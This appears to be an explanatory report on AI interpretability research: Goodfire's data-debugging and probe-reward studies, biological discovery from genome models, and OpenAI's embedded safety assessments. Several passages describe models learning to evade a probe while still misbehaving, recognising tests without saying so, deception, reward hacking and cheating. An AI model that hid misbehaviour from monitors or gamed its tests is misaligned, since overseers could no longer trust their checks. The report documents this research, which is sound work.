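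The researchers took 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They ran both answers through the earlier version, averaged its activations over each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences gave a direction for the flaw. They did the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, chosen answer minus rejected answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference aligned with the flaw's direction. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

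To test the ranking, they changed the data, repeated the DPO training and tried the new models on 120 harmful prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None on maths, following instructions or refusing safe requests |
| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
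| Remove all data from the worst 4 of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | None on maths |

Ranking all the pairs with the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read the pairs. The probe reduced harmful answers more than either alternative when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but less when they removed the smallest number. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000, generated 100 answers to each from both versions of the model, with and without the format instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. The probe therefore saves money only if a much smaller search would work or if a company reuses the result.

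### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) tries to find problems before training starts, whereas attribution starts after somebody has noticed one. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for its OLMo 3 models.

The researchers ran every answer through the model with an SAE attached. They grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped the pairs of chosen and rejected answers by topic. For each topic, they measured how much more common each group of features was in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same gap in the rest of the data. They did this because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features on every topic. Suppose 50% of the chosen answers about sensitive subjects contain links, compared with 20% of the rejected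 ones, and the gap in the rest of the data is 2 percentage points. The score is then 30 - 2 = 28. The researchers also split the data in half and kept only the results that pointed the same way in both halves.

The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Bhalla and colleagues think this is partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Both tests used prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with SAE features, so the method may be less accurate for behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

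Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose another way to look for such effects in advance. They average the activations that a dataset produces, add the average to the untrained model's activations while it runs, and check whether its behaviour becomes biased.

Goodfire searched Dolci and found examples that taught the model strange behavior. Many chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. Others taught the model to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics or to give links on sensitive subjects. The trained model almost always invented the links it gave. One group of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish, and the chosen answers described this in vivid detail. Ai2 (2026) points out that few researchers would have thought to test for that. Its article describes Goodfire's results but does not replicate them.

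### Which problems the methods could fix

To test their methods on a known flaw, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the training data for 5% of the prompts so that the answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions, and all four kinds of intervention sharply reduced this. Goodfire presents the result as evidence that it can both find and fix a planted flaw. The result is stronger evidence for fixing than for finding, because the researchers built their goblin direction from examples written for the purpose.

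DPO on Dolci made models of several sizes more willing to help with harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, while keeping much of the general ability they had gained from DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and steering worked properly only after the team changed which answers it applied to.

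Side effects were a bigger problem in an experiment on formatting. The team tried to reduce one habit at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis, but most methods reduced the others too. SAE features were more precise but removed less of the habit they targeted. Goodfire's Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that filtering data and shaping rewards have roughly the same effects and side effects, but the paper concludes that methods based on the same theory gave rather different results.

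Habits tied to particular kinds of prompt were the hardest to fix. The best intervention reduced all four that the team tried, including praise for bad physics, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented some. The formula treats a reward as a sum of separate concepts, but flattery about physics probably overlaps with flattery in general and with politeness. Adding a trait was easier. Increasing λ made a model steadily more playful, though its general ability fell roughly in proportion.

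### An outside test of filtering

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors that OLMo 3 7B seemed to pick up during its training as an assistant. They ranked 25,000 training examples with probes, a language model, a gradient-based method and a method inspired by Goodfire's attribution work, then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25%.

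For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Most of the habits appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. Their best guess is that the model already had an assistant-like character from earlier training, which almost any examples of an assistant would bring out.

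The methods did reduce misalignment in one test. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into harmless training data, the model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest reduced this to 2.7%, and the Goodfire-inspired method reduced it to 6.1%. Removing examples chosen by a language model eliminated the misaligned answers.

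Rosser and Lee used single answers instead of preference pairs and trained only a small addition to the model's weights, so their results don't directly contradict Goodfire's. A preference pair contrasts two answers directly, which may make what the model learns from it easier to locate and remove. But refusal was the one ordinary behavior that filtering clearly changed, and it is also the subject of Goodfire's attribution work, so Goodfire may have picked one of the easier cases.

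### Rewarding a model for what a probe detects

Filtering training data can't teach a model something the data lack, such as how to correct its own false claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours the ones that score well. They used probes as the reward. Checking a long answer for hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) normally takes a strong language model with web search, which is expensive to run on millions of attempts.

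The Goodfire team first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in answers written by Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's verdicts. One pair of probes finds the factual claims in an answer and estimates whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the program prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair scores the retractions and corrections, and these scores form the main part of the reward for training Gemma. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

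Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model produced. If the original made 100 false claims, the figure breaks down like this:

| Source of the reduction | False claims avoided or resolved |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections makes it more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve claims already made | 13 |
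| Remaining | 42 |

Running the trained model without the probes would give a 10% reduction. Even the untrained Gemma had a reduction of around 31% when it had the probes and could see its own corrections. The best result also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes could pick one. The whole system is useful, but the reward training accounts for much less than the full headline reduction.

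Scoring the first 300 rounds of training, however, cost only about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The side effects look small. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, and the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not become vaguer. In rare cases, repeated corrections made an answer degenerate.

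### The dispute over training on internal signals

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Amodei, proposes using interpretability partly as a test set, which a developer keeps out of training and uses to check the result. Critics fear that training on an internal signal makes it unreliable as a check. The model may learn to avoid detection by the probe while continuing to misbehave, which would falsely reassure the company. Some people in AI safety call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique".

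Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way, but argues that the details of the design matter and offers its hallucination work as evidence. The probes that detect false claims, which supplied none of the reward, still worked on the trained model. When the model ran without seeing its own corrections, these probes caught 61% of its false claims, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. The scoring probes, which supplied the reward, also picked corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's.

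This result is encouraging, but it comes from one behaviour in one fairly small model. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, although the researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand. They acknowledge that further training might change the outcome. Bhalla and colleagues also found some evidence that supports the critics. After they trained models while steering them towards refusal, the refusal vector had less effect, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored that effect. The experiment tested steering, not detection, but it shows that training can weaken a tool that works on a model's internals.

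Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the results so far are mixed. He thinks a probe might survive DPO but not long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He opposes a general ban because he sees no way to align a model without shaping its training, but he thinks spreading rewards across groups of cooperating agents is a bad idea. Goodfire has a commercial interest because it is building its data tools into Silico. Developers already shape training with data and outside judges, so Balsam's argument doesn't show that they also need internal signals. The case for internal signals is strongest where an outside judge can't see the problem, as with deception.

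Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition need little enough compute to run throughout training, while activation oracles and research agents could examine the finished model slowly and thoroughly. Goodfire calls this split hypothetical and notes that tools based on the same assumptions may fail together.

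A tool that is held out of training may still stop working afterwards. Suppose a model gives 1,000 bad answers in 10,000, and a held-out check flags 800 of them, or 80%. After training, it flags 160. If the check still catches 80% of bad answers, 200 remain and training has removed four fifths of them. If it catches only 20%, 800 remain. To find out how many remain, the company has to judge a random sample of answers by some means that doesn't depend on the model's activations. It can check for false claims by searching the web, but nobody has an equally dependable way to label deception, so a company that trained on a deception probe would have trouble telling these two outcomes apart.

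## Extracting scientific knowledge from models

Researchers try to learn science from a model in the hope that it has picked up regularities nobody has described yet. A genome model, for example, is trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, and it can't do this well without learning something about how genomes work.

A model that outperforms experts may not have learned anything new. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) list three possible reasons for its advantage: more computing power, a new way of reasoning with familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people lack. Computing power can't be taught, so they look for the other two.

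### From a feature to a discovery

Suppose a team finds that a feature in a genome model is active on certain stretches of DNA. The team first compares those stretches with existing databases. If they are the starts of genes, the model represents a known fact.

If a model's feature matches no known concept, researchers have to turn it into a claim they can test without the model, for instance that bacteria use a certain sequence to switch a gene off in the cold. The claim is a new hypothesis if no biologist has proposed it. Before paying for an experiment, researchers should check that the model relies on the feature, that the pattern holds in data from another source, and that no simpler statistic explains it.

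A hypothesis drawn from a model should be called a discovery only if it then holds up in an experiment, preferably in someone else's laboratory. Interpretability deserves credit for the discovery only if a simpler analysis of the same data would probably have missed it. Sometimes a model's outputs alone are enough to lead to a discovery. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that the model popEVE pointed to 123 genes that nobody had linked to developmental disorders, and that other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of them.

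### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play it chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction v, with most entries at zero, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activation at some step of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse line. If AlphaZero chose the line because it avoids something, the inequality reverses.

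The team filtered the directions in two ways. It used each direction to pick example positions, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether that version then found the right moves in the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team also dropped directions that it could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

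The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
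| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

After practising on the concept examples, the grandmasters together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no grandmaster practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison. The researchers made that comparison when they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, and the concept examples worked better.

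The method also found directions for concepts that people had already labelled, such as particular openings, so AlphaZero represents known facts about chess. The new hypothesis is that some of its ideas go beyond human principles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, because the resulting weakness would later justify giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural move but called AlphaZero's "clever". The experiment is modest evidence that people can learn such ideas. It would be harder to run in biology, which has no superhuman system that can be used to check people's answers.

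### The tree of life in Evo 2

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tested whether the Arc Institute's genome model represents how closely species are related. The test used more than 2,400 bacterial species and a standard evolutionary tree, in which the distance between species is based on mutations in 120 genes.

The team sampled random stretches of each genome rather than comparing the same gene across species, which would have proved little because similar sequences produce similar activations in almost any model. Each stretch was 4,000 letters long, and together they covered about 5% of the genome. The team averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 over the second half of every stretch to get one point per species.

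The points lay on a curved surface, or manifold, and distances along it rose roughly in line with evolutionary distances. Most of the exceptions involved one order of bacteria that lack cell walls. The team then trained a projection of the points into ten dimensions, where the angles between species matched the tree with a correlation of 0.98. When the team left whole branches out of the training, the correlation on those branches was about 0.9.

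A much simpler analysis might have found a lot of this. Species differ in how often particular letters and short combinations of letters appear in their DNA, and biologists have long known that related species tend to have similar frequencies. Goodfire could predict where a species lay in the ten dimensions from counts of combinations of up to four letters, again with a correlation of about 0.9. But it did not report how well the counts alone would predict distances on the tree, which would be the most useful comparison.

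Evo 2 therefore represents a known fact, probably in large part through the style of the DNA. The study proposed no new relationship between species that an experiment could confirm. Other biological models may not represent evolution as well. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, even though they filled in missing parts of a sequence well. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the models and the test were different.

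### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the neuroscience company Prima Mente, reads these fragments and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down the signals the model might be using before it could validate any of them in experiments and move towards regulatory approval.

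Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) studied a classifier built on Pleiades with data from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Probes showed that the model represented both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and estimated each feature's influence on the result. They had expected methylation to matter more, but the nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance all tracked fragment length.

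The researchers then tried to diagnose the disease from fragment length without the model. They computed seven measures, such as the median length and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They selected from these candidates on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They combined these into a score with a simple formula and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

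The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Measurements | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to establish that length is better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the lengths may also reflect something other than the disease. For example, if both studies handled patients' blood differently from other people's, a difference in fragment length could carry over from one study to the other.

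The formula scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's data, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a formula that failed to generalize to new data would get the same score. A study that included patients with both diseases could separate the two explanations.

The finding here is itself a simple statistic, fragment length. Cancer researchers already use it for early detection, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without a model. Goodfire's comparison suggests that an analyst who tested all three kinds of measurement would also have picked length. Goodfire argues that the model helped it narrow down a vast number of possible signals, which it calls "hypothesis triage". That is useful when the list of candidates is long, but in this case it may have been fairly short.

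Pleiades represents known properties of DNA fragments, and studying its features suggested the new hypothesis that fragment lengths can reveal Alzheimer's. Data from the 25 people provide some early support, but no experiment has established a biological mechanism, and validation in larger groups was still under way when Goodfire published. The result is better described as a promising hypothesis for now, although Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

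### Explanations for 4.2 million genetic variants

A child with symptoms of a rare disease may have a genetic variant that doctors can't interpret. ClinVar, a public database, contains about 4.2 million variants, and roughly 2 million are labeled "uncertain significance". In April 2026, Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* described EVEE, a system developed with the Mayo Clinic that gives each variant a score and a written explanation.

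A probe scores each variant by comparing Evo 2's activations on the normal and altered sequences. It uses the covariance of the activations, which measures how features occur together, because averaging the activations over the sequence would lose that information. The probe separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 labelled variants, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

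For the explanation, other probes detect known biological features, such as the places where a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages, and measure how much the variant changes each reading. A language model then writes a paragraph from the largest changes and some background on the gene. Goodfire had another language model grade the explanations for 154 well-documented variants. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written without the probe readings.

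Simple statistics can perform well on this kind of data. In *Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling* (2026), a classifier that used only a mutation's position in the protein p53 scored 0.84, while an ordinary trained model scored 0.98. An evolutionary geneticist, commenting on the Evo 2 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, worries that such models memorise which parts of the genome are evolutionarily conserved, which a far simpler method could measure. The preprint on Goodfire's system, *EVEE*, partly addresses this concern by reporting that the system still performs well at different levels of conservation.

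A probe can also do well by recognising the gene, because some genes have a much larger share of harmful variants than others. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, an unreviewed working page by the Goodfire researcher ching-goodfire, gives this warning. It describes MAPS, a sister system for proteins that covers only mutations that swap one amino acid for another. The MAPS test excluded proteins related to those in training. On an earlier test with 60 genes, two established predictors, AlphaMissense and REVEL, scored 0.963 and 0.949, better than every newly trained probe.

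The same page reports an earlier experiment on a protein model that gives a reason to be careful with the explanations. The readable changes alone separated harmful from harmless mutations with an AUROC of only 0.645 to 0.669. A single number based on the probability the model assigned to each mutation reached 0.873, and adding all the readable changes raised this only to 0.879. An explanation could therefore describe real changes in the model's activations without showing why the score is accurate. The experiment used a different model from EVEE, so EVEE's explanations may do better.

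Without a trained probe, Evo 2 also does not do well on every gene. *Beyond the Black Box* tested Evo 2's unmodified scores on variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood vessel disorder. On the 39 variants that all the methods could score, Evo 2 got 0.708 and AlphaMissense got 0.935. These figures are imprecise because only 11 of the 39 variants were probably harmless.

EVEE shows that Evo 2 represents many known facts about genomes. It also produces a hypothesis for every variant, but only about which known mechanism the variant might disrupt, because the probes can't detect others. The scores agreed with laboratory experiments that had tested large numbers of mutations in four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2. This agreement supports the scores but not the written explanations, which Goodfire says experts still need to review.

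Reclassifying a single variant takes much more evidence. *Deep generative models of LDLR protein structure to predict variant pathogenicity* describes an official process that combines clinical, genetic, population and functional evidence with expert review. The public dataset *EVEE* (2026) includes about 4,900 probe readings for each variant and the scores of rival methods. As experts reclassify uncertain variants, outside researchers could use the dataset to check how often EVEE's scores and explanations from April 2026 were right.

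### Features that match no label

In all three biological studies, researchers could compare the model with something they already knew how to measure. A feature that represented something new would have no known measurement to be compared with. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by how well they match. This is a sensible way to check a sparse autoencoder, but it would leave out a feature for an undiscovered mechanism.

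Most features without a match are probably not discoveries. A feature might be a fragment of a familiar concept, an artifact of the sequencing machine, or a pattern that would turn up even in a network with random weights. Testing them all could be expensive. Suppose a dictionary has 20,000 unmatched features, 100 of them represent real but unknown biology, and each experiment costs $5,000. Testing everything would cost $100 million, or $1 million per discovery.

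Now suppose a team can discard 95% of the worthless features before testing while keeping 80 of the 100 good ones. Testing the remaining 1,075 would cost about $5.4 million, or $67,000 per discovery. The team can filter features without understanding them by checking whether each one reappears when someone retrains the autoencoder, whether removing it makes the model's predictions worse, and whether simple counts of letters predict it equally well.

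The AlphaZero study used such filters, then taught the surviving concepts through examples without naming them. Biologists could try something similar by studying sequences that strongly activate a feature, predicting which new sequences will do so, and making some of those to test in cells. They would still have to decide what to measure, and if they saw no effect, they wouldn't know whether the feature was meaningless or they had measured the wrong thing.

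## How companies staff, fund and publish the work

An interpretability researcher's employer largely determines which models' internals she can examine, how much computing power she can use and what she may publish. The large laboratories have teams that study their own models. Goodfire, a startup, sells similar work to other companies. Transluce, a nonprofit, helped find the neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement.

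| | Team inside a laboratory | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it can open | The company's own, including unreleased ones | Open models, its customers' models and now some of OpenAI's | Open models; during a six-week pilot, it can also query a handful of OpenAI's |
| Computing | A share of the company's | Whatever investors and customers will pay for | Its own budget; OpenAI covers the cost during the pilot |
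| Income | The company's budget | Investors and customers | Donors; no payment from OpenAI for the pilot |
| Publishing | With the company's permission | Freely on open models, by agreement with clients on theirs | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Acting on findings | Can go straight to the people who train the model | Advises the client | Can go public and complain to an OpenAI board committee |

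### Teams inside the laboratories

An interpretability team inside an AI company can act quickly on what it finds. Anthropic's interpretability researchers take part in audits before release, when the company can still change the model. They also investigated the cyber incidents involving Claude. An outside group would have had to negotiate access first. Google DeepMind's research on probes informed the monitors that now run on Gemini in public use. OpenAI's work varies more in how soon it affects products. Leo Gao's team trains small sparse models to learn what circuits look like, and this research may not affect a product for years, while the probes in OpenAI's monitoring system already run on its agents.

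Interpretability findings contribute to audits, but they are one consideration among several when a company decides whether to release a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after its researchers had found that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so, which may have been the right decision. The teams are also small. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in total did this work full time.

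In return for this access, the researchers depend on one company for their salaries, computing and permission to publish. Outsiders can check the methods with the tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic release for open models, but they cannot use those tools to check what the companies report about Gemini or Claude.

### How Goodfire grew

Ho and his co-founders started Goodfire in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Contrary Research, which publishes favourable profiles of startups, calls Goodfire the leading interpretability research company, though Goodfire has few rivals of its size.

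Goodfire announced its first funding round in 2024, saying it would use the money to hire engineers and researchers and improve its technology. The second round came less than a year after the company's founding, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the third, which valued the company at $1.25 billion.

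| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Others included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

Menlo and B Capital each led a funding round after investing in the previous one. They therefore knew the company well, but a higher valuation would also raise the paper value of the shares they already held.

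Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's funding round, its first direct investment in another startup, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. That was 2% of the round, and it would have bought less than 2% of Goodfire, since the new investors together bought only part of the company. A stake that small gives an investor little control. Anthropic's endorsement may have been worth more than the money. Dario Amodei said in the announcement that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

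Much of the money pays for people the AI labs would also like to hire. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* describes a team that is drawn partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has written three of the most-cited papers in the field. Goodfire also takes on fellows.

Goodfire does both fundamental and applied research, and some of its staff do both. Dan Balsam, the technology chief, co-authored its January 2025 release of sparse autoencoders for two Llama models and now speaks for its commercial product. Researchers on the fundamental side seem to have a good deal of freedom. In 2026 the company published work that used single neurons, pieces of the weights or blocks of directions as the unit of study, and Nick Cammarata contributed to both the neuron work and the block work. This variety suggests that management probably did not impose a single agenda. In applied work, the client's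 problem determines what researchers study. Rakuten, for example, wanted to find personal data in messages, and Prima Mente wanted to know which signals in DNA fragments its model was using.

### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire's main product in 2025 was Ember, which it advertised as a universal platform that gave customers "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts. In 2026 its main product was Silico, the agent that runs interpretability experiments. Ember relied on features from sparse autoencoders, and Goodfire's own researchers have since shown that these features tend to break up curved representations. The change of product was sensible, but Goodfire had promised more for Ember than the science could support.

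Silico alone is unlikely to justify Goodfire's valuation. At $1,000 a month, a thousand users would bring in $12 million a year, and Goodfire would need more than twelve years at that rate to take in as much as it raised in February 2026. A thousand is also several times Ho's estimate of the number of full-time interpretability researchers. So Goodfire has to sell to engineers outside the field, or sign much larger contracts with a few companies that train expensive models. This gives it a strong reason to want the big laboratories as customers.

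Goodfire also works with scientific organisations. The Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute helped with its genetics research, and in July 2025 it announced a partnership with Radical AI on materials science. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, said in the 2025 funding announcement that Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2. Such quotations are weak evidence, because they usually come from partners who want the company to do well. The best-known results published since then, on the tree of life and genetic variants, mostly show that the model represents biology people already knew.

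Ai2 promotes Goodfire's work on training data as a benefit of releasing everything about a model. That openness also let Rosser and Lee run their own test of data filtering on an Ai2 model. Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to run their own tests of the research Goodfire does on OpenAI's unreleased models.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during that period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to IT之家's account of that report, which relied on unnamed sources, a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some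 other commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

Goodfire has a commercial reason to stay independent, because it plans to earn money from several laboratories rather than belong to one. Its independence is probably still better for safety, since OpenAI might not have shared a method it owned with Anthropic or Google. But Goodfire's most important customers would be the companies whose models most need outside scrutiny.

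Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, so a purchase would have brought him back. Gao, who works at OpenAI, was reportedly less impressed. A startup may therefore gain a great deal by impressing a chief executive before specialists agree on the evidence.

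### What Goodfire will do at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the announcement to the summer's incidents. It also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement from September.

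Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use its software to analyse models during training. They will focus on "model forensics", working out from a model's internal computations why it behaved as it did. They will look for known risks, and for odd behaviour that OpenAI's other monitors might miss. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

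Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and says nobody has explained what "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems means. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

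Mowshowitz's description seems right. A contractor who finds out why a training run is going wrong can do a lot of good, perhaps more than someone who writes a public report. But the public can't treat contractors as an independent check unless it knows who pays them, what they may examine and whether they may publish bad news.

### The other three agreements

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce can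 appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information and it may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests work on the released models but miss deception in an internal-only model, the public report would include only the first finding. The board committee will get the full version, so somebody with authority would know about both, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act.

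Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR proposed.

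These terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer, when two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they reported that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a person's. Their time on site came to at most 18 working days, compared with about 500 for six people over four months.

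In September Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

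Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has his own dispute with the company, but Transluce's published terms support his main point.

How much the missing access matters depends on what an assessor wants to know. To learn why a model cheated, Goodfire's researchers need its activations and training data far more than Slack messages. The messages would be much more useful for finding out whether managers ignored a warning about that model. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

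### Conflicts of interest

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its check on evaluators' employment doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they evaluate owns part of their organisation, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling that organisation. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a story in which an evaluator assesses his sister's company with money from their father's charity, while she offers to quadruple his salary.

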